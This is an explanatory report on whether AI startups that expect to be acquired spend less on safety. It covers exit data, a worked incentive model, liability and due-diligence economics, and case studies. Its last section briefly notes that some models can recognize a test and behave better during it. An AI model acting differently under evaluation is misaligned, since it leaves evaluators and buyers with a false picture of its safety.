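# How the prospect of being acquired affects safety investment in AI startups

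## Startup exits and the kinds of safety work at stake

A startup exit is when a company's founders and investors turn their shares into money, usually by selling the company or listing it on a stock market. Investors in AI startups expect an exit within some years, and most exits are sales to a larger company, the acquirer. It is an open question whether the prospect of a sale changes how much a startup invests in safety. Safety investment here means the money and staff time a company spends, or the delay it accepts, to reduce the chance or size of harm from its product. It includes testing, monitoring, documentation and holding back a launch. Economists and lawyers have written a good deal about how the prospect of a sale changes what startups invent, but very little about its effect on safety investment. Much of the evidence therefore has to come from formal models and from other industries,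 namely drugs, medical devices and self-driving cars.

### Why venture investors need an exit

Fast-growing technology startups raise much of their money from venture capital funds, which buy shares in young private companies. These funds are partnerships with a fixed term. NVCA's *2026 Yearbook* (2026), the annual report of the US venture industry's trade association, gives the usual term as ten years, with options to extend by a year or two. Pension funds, university endowments and wealthy families supply much of the capital. The venture firm that manages the fund collects this money over the first three to five years, and typically earns a yearly fee of 2 percent of the committed capital plus 20 percent of the profits. Young companies seldom pay dividends, so the fund usually has to sell its shares to realize a profit. If it buys shares in a startup in the third year of its term, it has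 roughly seven years to sell them.

Unlike founders and employees, investment funds usually hold preferred stock, which gives them their money back first in a sale and often comes with a board seat and a veto over major decisions such as a merger. Suppose a fund has paid $20 million for 40 percent of a company. If the company sells for $25 million, the fund takes $20 million and everyone else shares $5 million. The fund does better by giving up its priority and taking 40 percent of the price only if the company sells for more than $50 million. A founder who expects a price well under $20 million therefore gains nothing from work, including safety work, that would raise it only a little.

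Venture funds can run past their ten-year limit. NVCA quotes an investor at the J. Paul Getty Trust whose older funds have lasted 15, 18 and even 20 years. Investors can also sell their shares to one another while the company stays independent, and about $106 billion of such trades took place in 2025. But twenty companies accounted for 86 percent of that value, so investors in an ordinary startup still need a buyer for the company or a stock market listing. In 2025, the median time from a company's first venture funding was 5.08 years to a sale and 7.85 years to a listing.

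A listing and a sale also differ in who controls the product afterward. Lemley and McCreary (2020) point out in *Exit Strategy* that a listing is an exit for the investors while the founders go on running the company, but a sale is sometimes an exit for the founders too. The people who made the safety decisions usually live with the results after a listing, whereas after a sale the acquirer does, having judged those decisions from outside, in a private inspection before it paid. Listings are also out of reach for most companies. Half of the venture-backed companies that went public in 2025 were worth more than $1.05 billion beforehand. The median price among sales was $150 million, and that overstates the typical price, since only 193 of 1,396 sales had a public price. NVCA suspects that the rest were mostly distressed sales and purchases made to hire the staff.

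### How many exits are sales

The text of the NVCA yearbook lists 1,463 exits in the United States in 2025, including 1,396 mergers or acquisitions and 49 initial public offerings. A chart in the same yearbook shows 1,029 acquisitions, 315 private equity buyouts and 66 public listings. The totals differ, but sales make up about 95 percent of exits in both. Disclosed sale prices totaled $109 billion, close to the $105 billion value of the public offerings.

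These percentages describe only companies that reach an exit. Lemley and McCreary cite an estimate that only 30 percent of startups with seed funding, the earliest outside money, do so. The percentages also depend on how an exit is defined. PitchBook and NVCA's *Venture Monitor* (2026), a quarterly report on the same market, counts an exit when a company's shares first become publicly traded or when another entity buys the majority of them. This definition excludes bankruptcies and poorly fits licence-and-hire deals, in which a large company hires a startup's leaders and licenses its technology without buying the company.

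The split between sales and listings has to be estimated for AI companies. Fortune's *In 2025 so far, 40% of VC exit value stems from AI* (2025) reports that PitchBook counted a record 317 AI exits by early October 2025. If that count covers the same US market as the yearbook's, sales would make up 79 percent of AI exits even if all 66 listings in 2025 were AI companies. The true share must be higher, because some of the listings were not AI companies, including a bank-like payments company and a maker of electric aircraft.

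Most AI startups that get acquired are probably small and young. Peter Walker of Carta, which keeps share registers for startups, found that at least 30 percent of the companies on its books acquired in 2025 were AI companies. His *200 Startups on Carta Were Acquired in Q3 2025* (2025) reports that about half of all the acquisitions involved companies at the seed stage or earlier. The pace has since risen. Carta's *For startups seeking an exit in 2026, AI-powered growth is the difference* (2026) counts 421 acquisitions in the first half of 2026, 16 percent more than a year earlier. *AIming high* (2026), from the market research firm CB Insights, counts 447 AI exits of all kinds in the second quarter of 2026, more than in any other sector.

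The best-known AI developers are exiting differently, through very large acquisitions and stock market listings. In the first half of 2026, according to PitchBook and NVCA, the rocket company SpaceX bought the AI developer xAI for $250 billion, agreed to buy the coding startup Cursor for $60 billion, and then listed its own shares at a value of $1.7 trillion. The chipmaker Cerebras also listed, and OpenAI and Anthropic filed confidentially to do so. Yet NVCA (2026) counted only 18 venture-backed companies that went public in the third quarter, while AI companies had received 82.7 percent of venture investment in US startups since January. At this rate, the stock market will not provide exits for a great deal of that capital.

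*The Great Start-up Sellout and the Rise of Oligopoly* (Ederer and Pellegrino, 2023) traces the exits of US venture-backed companies from 1985 to 2019. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, stock market listings greatly outnumbered sales. By 2019 there were just over 100 listings and more than 900 sales. The number of venture-backed companies rose steeply over the same years, so a shortage of startups cannot explain the change. Ederer and Pellegrino connect the shift to the growing market power of large firms, but they call their evidence suggestive and leave the causal question to further research.

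### The argument that planning for a sale does harm

Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, and McCreary make the fullest case against the exit model. Venture investors earn their return by selling, so they and the founders plan for a sale from the beginning. The article cites a guide that advises founders to work out on "day one" who the buyer will be. The most likely buyer is the dominant firm in the startup's own market or a neighbouring one. That firm gets the technology and also removes a company that might have displaced it, so it can outbid anyone who wants only the technology. Lemley and McCreary call the resulting focus on exit "pathological". They argue that it entrenches dominant firms, cuts short the technologies that might have replaced them, and deprives the public of products that acquirers buy and then shut down. Their remedies include easier stock market listings, better markets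 for private shares, taxes on some sales and limits on who may buy. *Coopting Disruption* (2024) makes the related argument that consumers end up with small improvements to large firms' existing products instead of something new.

This argument is about competition and innovation, so its conclusions do not apply unchanged to safety. The clearest difference arises when an acquirer closes a product down. Economists call buying a rival to eliminate it a killer acquisition and count it as a loss, but closing a dangerous product may prevent harm. A large, dominant acquirer also faces less pressure from rivals to improve anything, including safety, though it has more money and reputation to lose in an accident than a ten-person company does. The argument's point about timing does apply to safety. If founders choose their product, hires and spending with a buyer in mind from the first day, the buyer's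 expected attitude to safety can affect decisions made years before any offer.

The standard reply is that there would be fewer startups if they could not be sold. Bobby Franklin, NVCA's president, says: "Exits drive distributions. Distributions drive recommitments. Recommitments drive new fund formation." Distributions are the payments that funds make to their own investors, who can then commit money to the next fund. When exits slow, less money is available for new funds. Between 2022 and 2024 US venture funds returned $322 billion less to their investors than they took in, and 101 new firms raised a first fund in 2025, down from 457 in 2021. NVCA lobbies for easier mergers and has an interest in the argument, but the logic does not depend on who presents it. A founder who can sell a half-finished product to a company with factories, lawyers and customers will attempt projects that would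 be hopeless alone. *Startup Acquisitions* (Benkert, Letina and Liu, 2025) traces economists' models of that incentive back to a 1988 paper by Eric Rasmusen.

The reply is an incomplete defence of the exit model on safety grounds because it concerns how many companies enter a risky field, while safety also depends on how careful each one is. If making startups easier to sell increases the number of companies by 50%, expected harm stays level only if the average company becomes a third less dangerous. New entrants might achieve that, for example by selling safer products that displace less safe ones, but the argument about capital doesn't guarantee it.

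### Four kinds of safety work

Safety investment covers several kinds of work, and an acquisition affects them very differently. It is useful to distinguish them by whether an acquirer can do the work later and how much that would cost.

Safety engineering and testing change a product or find its faults. A startup that builds a coding agent, a program that writes and runs software on its own, might limit which files the agent can touch and test it with hostile instructions before releasing it to customers. An acquirer can repeat such tests and fix much of what they find. The retrofit cost, meaning the cost of adding safety after a product is built compared with building it in, depends on the fault. A permission check between the agent and a customer's files may take a few days to add. If the fault is in what the underlying model learned, the acquirer may have to retrain the model.

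A company's staffing and procedures determine who looks for problems and who may act on them. In an AI startup, this could mean an engineer with authority to stop a release and a fixed routine for reviewing every serious failure. Larger organisations often have a full safety management system, which formally combines policy, risk assessment, checking and training. An acquirer that already runs such a system can have an advantage because it can extend the system to the startup. Most targets have little of this in place. Benkert and colleagues cite a Federal Trade Commission study of the smaller acquisitions that Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft made from 2010 to 2019, which found that more than half of the purchased companies had fewer than ten employees. If people who knew where the product was weak leave at the sale, the acquirer cannot replace their knowledge by hiring.

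Evidence that outsiders can check includes test reports, records of training data and logs of failures. For example, a startup whose model helps nurses decide which patients to see first can record every case in which a nurse overruled the model. A hospital, regulator or acquirer can later use those records to see where the model goes wrong. An acquirer can pay for new tests, but it cannot recover a log that nobody kept. Keeping the log takes little effort at the time, but a hurried founder can easily skip it.

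Delay means holding a product back until somebody understands its risks. A startup about to publish a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run the model on their own machines, might wait two months while testers try to use it for cyberattacks. A company living on its last funding round would have to pay salaries during those months and might lose its place in the market. An acquirer can't add this delay later, because nobody can recall weights that other people have copied. It can only hold back the next version. Any early launch raises a weaker form of the same problem. The median time between first funding and sale is five years, so a product may have been in use for a long time before a richer acquirer takes charge of it.

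### Three claims about the effect of a sale

The discouragement claim is that founders who expect to sell do less safety work than they otherwise would, because they pay for it now, much of the benefit arrives after they have left, and buyers will not pay for work they cannot see. The transfer claim is that the safety work still gets done, but the acquirer does it and pays for it. That would be sensible where the acquirer can do it more cheaply and the product does little damage in the meantime. A third possibility is that founders who want to sell take more care, because buyers pay more for a company with a clean record and good evidence of safety, or refuse to buy one without them.

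Low safety spending before a sale fits both the discouragement claim and the transfer claim. Researchers can distinguish between them by looking at what happens after the purchase.

| Claim | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Discouragement | Startups that expect a sale test less, keep fewer records or launch sooner than similar startups that expect to stay independent, and the gaps remain after the sale | No difference once the comparison allows for age, size and cash |
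| Transfer | Acquirers add the missing work soon after buying, at a reasonable cost, and few people come to harm before then | Acquirers leave the gaps open, or the serious harm comes before the sale |
| Reward | Prices rise with evidence of safety, buyers abandon deals over poor records, and startups do more safety work as a sale approaches | Prices and completed deals show no relation to safety |

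Different claims about how the prospect of acquisition affects safety investment can be true for different kinds of safety work. An acquirer might reward a startup for its test reports and take over its procedures, but have no way to remedy a premature launch.

Evidence of this sort is hard to collect. Private companies rarely publish what they spend on safety, and serious accidents are too rare for anyone to learn much about a single firm from them. Startups that plan to sell also differ from other startups. They may have less cash or work on products that make sense only as part of a larger one, and either could explain a small testing budget. The most convincing comparison would follow similar companies through a change that made it easier for only some of them to be acquired. A drop in reported failures after a sale may mean that the acquirer repaired the product, but it could also mean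 that the acquirer withdrew the product or stopped counting failures.

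## When a founder who expects to sell will pay for safety

There is very little data on what startups spend on safety, so this section uses an illustrative model to work out what the decision to spend should depend on. The model is this report's own, and its numbers, in millions of dollars, are invented. A founder must decide whether to do one piece of safety work, such as a round of testing and repairs, before knowing whether the company will find a buyer.

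| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| c | Cost of the safety work if the founder does it now | 2 |
| H | Harm if an accident happens | 100 |
| Δp | Amount by which the work lowers the chance of an accident | 0.08 |
| λ | Share of the harm that falls on the owner, for example through lawsuits and lost customers | 0.5 |
| q | Chance that the company finds a buyer | 0.8 |
| d | Chance that the buyer notices missing work before paying | 0.5 |
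| k | Retrofit cost, as a multiple of c | 1.5 |
| A | Assets of the company if it stays independent | 5 |

The work costs 2 and lowers expected harm by ΔpH = 8, so it is well worth doing for society. The founder weighs the cost against a different amount, namely what the work will save the founder on average:

q·d·min(λΔpH, kc) + (1 − q)·Δp·min(λH, A)

Here "min" means the smaller of the two amounts in brackets. The part before the plus sign covers a sale. A buyer that notices the missing work can accept the risk, which costs it λΔpH = 4 on average, or retrofit the product for kc = 3, so it retrofits and takes 3 off the price. The founder loses that 3 only if there is a sale and the buyer notices, so doing the work saves 0.8 × 0.5 × 3 = 1.2 on average. The part after the plus sign covers a company that stays independent. An accident would then cost its owner 50, but the company has only 5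 to lose, so the work saves 0.2 × 0.08 × 5 = 0.08 on average. The total saving of 1.28 is less than the work's cost of 2, so the founder skips it, even though it is worth 8 to society.

The result depends heavily on what the buyer can see. If d rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the founder saves 2, which just covers the cost of the safety work.

The model treats the founder as the sole owner, interested only in money, and assumes that no accident happens before the company either sells or settles down to independence. It also assumes that the buyer can pay for any accident in full and deducts the whole cost of any risk it notices from the price. If the two sides split that cost evenly, the savings from a sale fall from 1.2 to 0.6. The model also ignores other reasons a founder might have to do safety work, such as not wanting to hurt anyone or having customers who ask for test results.

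### Companies with little to lose

The savings for an independent company are tiny because no court can make a company pay more than it owns. Lawyers call a company that could owe more than it owns judgment-proof. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) reasons that someone with $30,000 who might owe $100,000 after an accident treats the debt as if it were $30,000. In his model, people with very few assets take no care, and above that level care rises with assets. Being judgment-proof also encourages people to take up dangerous activities. Shavell's example is a utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

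The severity of the problem depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take proper care. Suppose safety work costs 2 and cuts the chance of an accident from 10 percent to 2 percent. Under strict liability, an independent company needs assets of 25 before the work pays for itself (0.08 × 25 = 2). Under negligence it needs only 20, because taking care removes its liability entirely (0.10 × 20 = 2). Shavell treats care as effort that doesn't reduce the assets available to pay a claim. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn, 2002) found that strict liability can produce more care than negligence when care costs money, as testing does. Under either rule, a startup with assets of 5 has far too little to lose for the threat of a lawsuit to persuade it to spend 2.

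A sale puts the product in the hands of an owner that can pay. This helps or hurts depending on how much the startup itself had to lose:

| Company's assets | Founder's savings with no prospect of a sale | Founder's savings with an 80 percent chance of a sale |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.40 | 1.28 |
| 18.75 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 60 | 4.00 | 2.00 |

The prospect of a sale triples the poor company's incentive, though not by enough to change its decision. The company with 60 has a clear reason to do the work if it expects to stay independent, but it only breaks even with an 80 percent chance of a sale and would skip the work with a 90 percent chance. At these numbers, the prospect of a sale weakens the incentive only for companies with more than 18.75, the point where the price cut a founder can expect in a sale (d × 3 = 1.5) equals the expected loss from an accident if the company stays independent.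 The discouragement claim therefore fits well-funded AI companies better than startups with ten employees, which have little financial reason to be careful even without a sale.

Shavell also considered possible remedies. One is to extend liability to another party that has assets and some control over the risk, such as a parent company. An acquirer fits this description, but it gains control only after the founder has decided what to test. Another remedy is compulsory insurance, because companies with few assets have little reason to buy it voluntarily. For the person with $30,000, seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. But compulsory insurance improves care only if the insurer can see how careful the customer is. An insurer that can't has the same problem as an acquirer with a low d, and its cover may even make the customer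 less careful. A third remedy is to require a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as solutions to the judgment-proof problem*, warns that such requirements can keep out some parties undesirably. Requiring AI startups to hold 60 before launching a product would make the founder in the example careful, but it would also keep out most small companies, including safe ones.

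### Safety work that the buyer can't see

The detection term d comes from the economics of hidden quality. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses the example of used cars, whose owners know their faults while buyers do not. Suppose the cars' values to their owners are spread evenly from 0 to 2, and each car is worth 1.5 times as much to a buyer. At a price of 1, only owners whose cars are worth 1 or less to them will sell. The average car on offer is then worth 0.5 to its owner and 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody will pay 1. At any lower price, the better cars leave the market, and the average remaining car is again worth less to buyers than the price. No cars are sold, even though buyers value every car more than its owner does.

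The market for startups doesn't collapse like this, partly because buyers inspect companies before they pay. But Akerlof's reasoning shows that the model above overstates how much careful founders gain, because it assumes that a buyer who finds nothing wrong pays the full price. Suppose that 40 of every 100 startups skip the safety work and that buyers know this. With d = 0.5, inspections catch 20 of them, which leaves 20 careless startups among the 80 that pass. Each of those 20 has an expected cost of 4, so a sensible buyer takes 1 off the price of each of the 80. A careful founder now loses 1 too, and the advantage over a founder who gets caught shrinks from 3 to 2. The careful founder's total savings fall from 1.28 to 0.88. In Akerlof's words, the returns for good quality "accrue mainly to the entire group" of sellers.

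Careful founders can escape this if they can prove what they did. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes company officers who show prospective investors an audited financial statement, an earnings forecast and an impressive demonstration of new technology. The seller has chosen all of this material, so a wary buyer should ask what is missing. If any startup that had done the safety work could cheaply show test reports and failure logs, a buyer could treat their absence as a sign that the founder had skipped the work. That would have the same effect as raising d to 1. The founder's savings would be 2.48, and the work would be worth doing. But the buyer has to know which records a careful startup would have, which is easier for an established kind of product, such as a car, than for a new kind of AI agent.

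### Buyers who don't want the product

The buyers discussed so far wanted to keep the product running. In Rasmusen (1988), *Entry for Buyout*, an established company buys a new rival to avoid competing with it, so a founder can profit from starting a company that would lose money on its own. In one numerical version of the model, the newcomer spends 300 on production capacity and would earn back only 299 by competing, but the established company pays 712 to buy it. Rasmusen notes that the strategy works less well when there are several established companies or several potential newcomers.

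When a buyer plans to close the product, the price depends mainly on how much trouble the startup can cause. The buyer has nothing to retrofit and no future accidents to worry about, so missing safety work doesn't lower the price. If half of the likely buyers plan to do this, the founder's savings in the example fall from 1.28 to 0.68.

The same applies when the buyer mainly wants the staff. Benkert and colleagues give the example of Drop.io, a file-sharing startup that Facebook bought in 2010 and promptly shut down, moving its chief executive to a new role.

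Starting a company in order to sell it also makes the judgment-proof problem worse. A company that would lose money on its own probably has little to lose in an accident, and it might not exist without the hope of a buyout.

### When the buyer leaves the risk in place

The transfer claim, that the acquirer does the safety work the founder skipped, holds only some of the time in the example. If the founder does nothing, there is a 40 percent chance that a buyer notices the risk and retrofits the product for 3. In the other 60 percent of cases the risk remains, because the buyer missed it or the company never sold. The average cost to society is 6, made up of 1.2 in retrofits and 4.8 in harm, compared with 2 if the founder had done the work at the start.

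If retrofitting is more expensive, even a buyer that sees the problem may not fix it. With k = 2.5, a retrofit costs 5 but saves the buyer only 4, so the buyer takes 4 off the price and leaves the problem in place. The retrofit would still be worth doing for society because it would prevent 8 in expected harm, but the owner bears only half of that harm. The larger price cut raises the founder's savings to 1.68, which is still less than the 2 it would cost the founder to do the work. Neither of them does it, and all 8 in expected harm remains. The early release of a model's weights is an extreme case, because no retrofit is possible.

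Stricter liability for the buyer does little to make the founder close a gap now if the gap is cheap to close later. With k = 1.5, even raising the owner's share of the harm from 0.5 to 1 leaves the founder's savings at 1.28, because a buyer that notices the gap would still retrofit for 3 and an unsold startup would still have only 5 to lose. With k = 2.5, raising the share from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the price cut to 4.8, which is just enough to make the founder do the work.

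### Safety shared along an AI supply chain

The closest formal work on AI safety is about supply chains in which one company develops a general-purpose AI model and others adapt it and sell products based on it. Like a founder who expects to sell, the developer does its safety work first, and another company then decides how much to add.

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models one developer and several competing companies that use its AI model, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancellations. The developer first decides how much safety training to do. Each agency then bargains with it over an access fee, adds its own safety training, and competes for customers. In the basic version, only the agencies pay for accidents, but the developer still has a reason to invest in safety because a safer model is worth more to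 the agencies and so earns higher fees.

Each agency has a target level of safety and tops up whatever the developer supplies to reach it. The developer may invest less than is best for the industry as a whole because bargaining gives it only part of the benefit. Suppose it charges flat subscriptions, captures half of the gain from each deal, and collects safety training data whose contribution to the agencies' safety is proportional to the square root of the amount collected. As long as the agencies are still topping up, Tsoy's formulas imply that the developer collects a quarter of the data that would maximize the industry's combined profit. The agencies bargain separately, although they would all gain if they jointly paid the developer to do more.

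As long as the agencies make up the developer's shortfall, each separately and at a higher total cost, the final products are no less safe. This is a fairly benign form of the transfer claim. The products are less safe than they should be only if the best level for the industry is above the agencies' target. But Tsoy's model covers ordinary errors that more training data can reduce, and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. It also puts no limit on what companies can pay after an accident, so the judgment-proof problem doesn't arise.

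Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, get a less reassuring result from a simpler model. A general developer raises safety from zero, and then a specialist that adapts the AI model for one use can raise it further. Each company's cost grows with the square of the safety it adds, while revenue grows in proportion to final safety. The companies agree beforehand how to split the revenue. If they split it evenly and all the cost and revenue coefficients are 1, each company adds 0.25, for a final safety of 0.50, and makes a profit of 0.1875.

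Now suppose that a regulator requires the specialist, but not the developer, to reach a safety level of 0.49. The product is already safer than that, but the specialist now has to reach 0.49 even if the developer does nothing. The developer therefore does nothing, and its profit rises to 0.245. The specialist does all the safety work and is left with a profit of about 0.005. Final safety falls to 0.49. By the same formulas, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 backfires, and weaker minimums in that range do more damage. One just above 0.375 lowers final safety by almost a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule of this kind backfires in their basic model however the companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share.

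Rules that bind both companies can work much better. With a minimum of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist, final safety doubles to 1 and each company's profit rises to 0.25. The companies could not reach this result through a promise alone, because the specialist moves last and would earn more by adding less safety than it had agreed to.

Tsoy does not find the backfiring effect, and attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' model having simpler costs and not directly modeling competition and bargaining. The order of events probably matters too. In the backfiring example, the developer's share is fixed before it decides how much to invest, so it can leave work to the specialist without losing any of its share. In Tsoy's model, the fee comes after the investment, so a developer that does less safety work leaves its customers with more to do, and they pay it less.

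The sale of a startup resembles Tsoy's model in this respect, because the buyer sets its price after the founder has done or skipped the work. A rule that binds only the buyer can therefore make the founder more careful. Suppose k = 2.5 and the buyer prefers to accept the risk. If the law required buyers to fix any gap they found, the buyer would take 5 off the price instead of 4. The founder's savings would rise from 1.68 to 2.08, making the work worth doing. The rule would do less good if it made buyers reluctant to look for gaps, or if the parties had fixed the price before the founder did the work.

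The travel agencies and the specialist in the two supply chain models can see how much safety work the developer has done, whereas an acquirer sees only part of what the founder did. Tsoy finds that dividing existing liability differently between the developer and its customers doesn't change the investment, because the fees adjust to offset it. But a startup's price can't adjust this way to a risk that the buyer hasn't noticed.

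A sale also happens only once, so a founder who has received the full price in cash does not lose future fees if the model turns out to be unsafe, as a developer that charges for access can. The acquirer no longer has to share the benefits of safety work with a separate supplier. If a travel company bought the developer of its chatbot, for example, it would keep everything it saved by making the next version safer, which removes the bargaining problem in Tsoy's model for its own products. It would still bear the consequences of any safety work the founder had left out of the version already in use.

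## What a buyer can find out before paying

Due diligence is the buyer's inspection of a company before committing to buy it, and it often lasts only a few weeks. In the founder's example above, it determines d, the chance that the buyer notices missing safety work. The founder breaks even on that work only when d reaches 0.8. After the inspection, the two sides sign a contract that sets the price. The buyer pays at the closing, which may come the same day, or many months later if regulators have to approve the purchase.

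### Documents, tests and interviews

A buyer usually starts by listing the documents it wants to see. The law firm Haynes Boone advises buyers to ask about a company's training data sources, incident history, AI model governance and human oversight. According to the *M&A Annual Review 2025* from Morrison Foerster, another law firm, AI due diligence now commonly covers risk assessments and bias audits too. These requests could produce test reports and failure logs, but most items on both firms' lists concern policies, contracts and legal claims, which a startup could answer without showing how its product behaves under attack. If nobody has measured how often the product fails, the buyer can find out that the measurements are missing but not what the failure rate is.

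The buyer's engineers can also run the product, read its code and try to break it. In a few days they might find that a coding agent can access a customer's files without a permission check. They are much less likely to find a failure that appears only after months of use or with one customer's unusual data. Sellers also restrict this kind of access. The most likely buyer is often a rival and the deal may fall through, so a startup has good reason to withhold its code and model weights until the deal is signed. An outside firm can run the tests under a confidentiality agreement instead, but the buyer may then see only a summary.

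Interviews can reveal what nobody recorded, such as which tests the company dropped to meet a launch date. But the founders usually choose who talks to the buyer. Most employees don't yet know about the sale, and those who do often own shares and want it to go through. A buyer with a specific suspicion can press harder, as Uber did when it had investigators question the founders of Otto, a self-driving truck startup.

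### Written assurances and money held back

The sale contract contains a long list of factual statements by the seller, called representations and warranties. The seller might state that the company obeys the law, owns its software and has told the buyer about every serious incident. If a statement is false, the buyer can claim compensation. These statements can cover facts that the seller knows but no inspection would uncover.

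The effect on safety of the statements a startup signs for a buyer depends on their wording. A startup that never tested its product can truthfully state that it knows of no serious defect. Testing can only make that statement harder to sign, so it gives founders a reason not to test. A startup can truthfully state that it ran certain tests before each release, and attach the results, only if it ran them.

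Sellers are promising less about cybersecurity, the closest topic to product safety for which there are good figures. *Private M&A Deal Trends to Watch* (2026), the law firm Fasken's summary of a study by the deal-services company SRS Acquiom, covers more than 2,300 sales of private companies. The share in which the seller gave no assurance about cybersecurity rose from 5 percent in 2024 to 22 percent in 2025. Fasken suggests that rapid developments in AI may have made sellers wary. If so, they will probably be at least as reluctant to promise anything about how an AI model behaves.

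Buyers commonly put part of the price in escrow, an account that a third party holds for a time, to pay for claims. SRS Acquiom found an escrow or some other security in 92 percent of private deals. In 2025, the median amount set aside for false assurances in deals without insurance was 10 percent of the price, which would be $15 million on a $150 million sale.

An escrow gives the buyer more time to find a problem. In the founder's example, suppose the buyer misses half of all gaps before paying, and a successful claim recovers the full retrofit cost. The safety work then pays for itself if 60 percent of the missed gaps are found and lead to such a claim while the money is still in escrow (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8). That is a lot to expect, because the sellers' assurances last a median of 15 months in deals of up to $50 million, according to SRS Acquiom's *July 2026 M&A Insights Newsletter*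 (2026). A rare but serious product fault could easily take longer to appear.

### Insurance against false assurances

Many buyers now insure themselves against false assurances with representations and warranties insurance, or deal insurance for short. Fasken reports these policies in about 46 percent of deals. The American Bar Association's 2025 study, summarized on the legal news site Mondaq, found references to them in 63 percent of its sample. *Transaction Liability Market Update 2025*, from the insurance broker Lockton, describes policies for companies worth as little as $10 million.

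This insurance removes most of the benefit of an escrow. In about 65 percent of the policies Lockton arranged in 2024 and 2025, the buyer could recover money for a false general assurance only from the insurer, unless the seller had committed fraud. The median escrow for such claims is also far smaller in insured deals, at 0.5 percent of the price, or $750,000 on a $150 million sale. A founder who skipped safety work, didn't lie about it and passed the inspection can therefore expect to keep nearly all the money.

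Lockton's records show little sign that sellers become careless with their assurances when they no longer have to pay for mistakes. Buyers had made claims on 7 percent of the 2024 policies that left the seller owing nothing, and on 6 percent of those under which the seller still bore some of the loss. For 2025 policies, the figure was 3 percent for both. Buyers will make more claims on these policies, so the gap may widen. The figures also cover assurances of every kind, and safety is probably a small part of them. According to *2026 Global Transaction Solutions Claims Study Highlights* (2026), from Aon, another large broker, financial statements, major contracts, compliance with laws and intellectual property account for about 85 percent of the money paid on North American policies since 2019. Product safety falls within the remaining 15 percent, along with all other subjects, except for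 any cases that insurers recorded as breaches of the law.

About half of the claims in Aon's study arrived more than a year after closing, in many cases after the escrow had expired. Insurance helps the buyer because a policy typically covers general assurances for three years. But the National Law Review explains that it covers only losses from statements that were untrue on the day the seller made them, not losses from how the business performs later. The buyer also bears the first part of any loss, usually 0.45 to 0.60 percent of the company's value. On a $150 million purchase, that is $675,000 to $900,000, enough to pay for a good deal of retrofitting.

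The insurer reviews the buyer's findings and normally excludes problems the buyer already knows about and subjects the buyer did not examine. A buyer that finds a safety gap therefore has to cover it through a lower price or a special escrow for that problem. SRS Acquiom reports that special escrows are becoming more common.

### Yahoo and Taewoong Medical

When the telecoms company Verizon bought Yahoo's internet business, data breaches at Yahoo lowered the price. The companies signed in July 2016 at about $4.83 billion. In the contract, Yahoo denied having had any significant data breach, although it already had evidence that someone had stolen its user database. It disclosed two breaches later that year. According to Fortune (2017), Verizon's chief executive suggested a price cut of as much as $925 million, which Yahoo's board refused. In February 2017 the companies announced a cut of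 $350 million, about 7 percent, to roughly $4.48 billion.

Besides accepting a lower price, Yahoo agreed to pay half of any later costs from third-party lawsuits and most government investigations into the breaches. It also remained responsible for shareholder lawsuits and investigations by the Securities and Exchange Commission. In return, Verizon could no longer use the breaches as grounds for refusing to close the deal.

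Verizon inspected Yahoo before signing and still agreed to the full price. It could renegotiate because the breaches came out between signing and closing. When a small startup's sale is signed and closed on the same day, the buyer has no such interval. Yahoo also still existed after the sale and held valuable stakes in Asian companies, so it could pay its half of the later costs. When a whole startup is sold, the money goes to its investors, founders and employees, and a buyer without an escrow or insurance would have to pursue them one by one.

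The defect at Taewoong Medical, a South Korean maker of stents, became known only after the buyer had paid. Stents are small mesh tubes that hold open a blocked passage, in this case mostly in the digestive system. The Japanese company Olympus announced the purchase in February 2023 for about $370 million. It owed $255.5 million at closing and up to $114.5 million more depending on technical and revenue milestones over two years, according to European Pharmaceutical Review's *Manufacturer retracts acquisition deal due to “data integrity issues”*. Labmate Online's *Taewoong Medical Co, Ltd to be Acquired by Olympus* gave the expected closing date as 30 June 2023, but Olympus (2024) did not announce the closing until 24 January 2024.

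Olympus then found problems with the integrity of data about Taewoong's products, which it said were inconsistent with the assurances it had received. It undid the purchase 43 days after closing, on 7 March according to *Data credibility voids Olympus’ $370M buyout of Taewoong Medical* (Chu, 2024). The former shareholders refunded the money and Olympus agreed to return the shares. Olympus is an experienced maker of medical devices and had eleven months between announcing the deal and closing it, but it discovered the problem only after it owned the company. An inspection that relies on a company's own records can miss problems if those records are unreliable.

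The reversal protected Olympus but did not by itself protect patients, because the products went back to their former owners. A week later, Taewoong began recalling a bronchial stent in Canada because some devices might not expand and compress as intended, according to Health Canada's recall notice. It is unclear whether the recall was related to the data problems.

An AI startup would be harder to hand back, because after six weeks its engineers may have joined the buyer's teams, its code may be part of the buyer's products, and dozens of investors and employees may have spent the proceeds. The Yahoo and Taewoong cases are also known because somebody found the defect. Sales with undetected defects leave no such record, so these two cases can't show how often inspections work.

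### What an inspection of an AI model can show

A buyer with three weeks to examine a startup that sells a coding agent can run evaluations, which are standard sets of tasks with scored results, to see how often the agent deletes the wrong file or leaks a password. If the agent completes 3,000 realistic tasks with no serious failure, the buyer can be about 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. An agent that handles 100,000 tasks a day could still have up to 100 serious failures a day. This estimate also holds only if the test tasks resemble what customers ask for and the agent behaves the same way for customers as it does in tests. Some models can recognize a test and may behave better during it.

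Red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a product cause harm, is better at finding rare failures because the testers don't wait for them to happen by chance. A successful attack proves that the product has a weakness, but a failed one is much weaker evidence that it has none, because the next attacker may have more time or a better idea.

Incident logs can cover far more use than a buyer could simulate. A year of customers' tasks might include tens of millions of runs, with real mistakes and hostile users. To interpret a log, though, the buyer needs to know how many tasks the agent handled and how the startup decided what counted as an incident, because an empty log may mean either that the product is safe or that nobody recorded the incidents.

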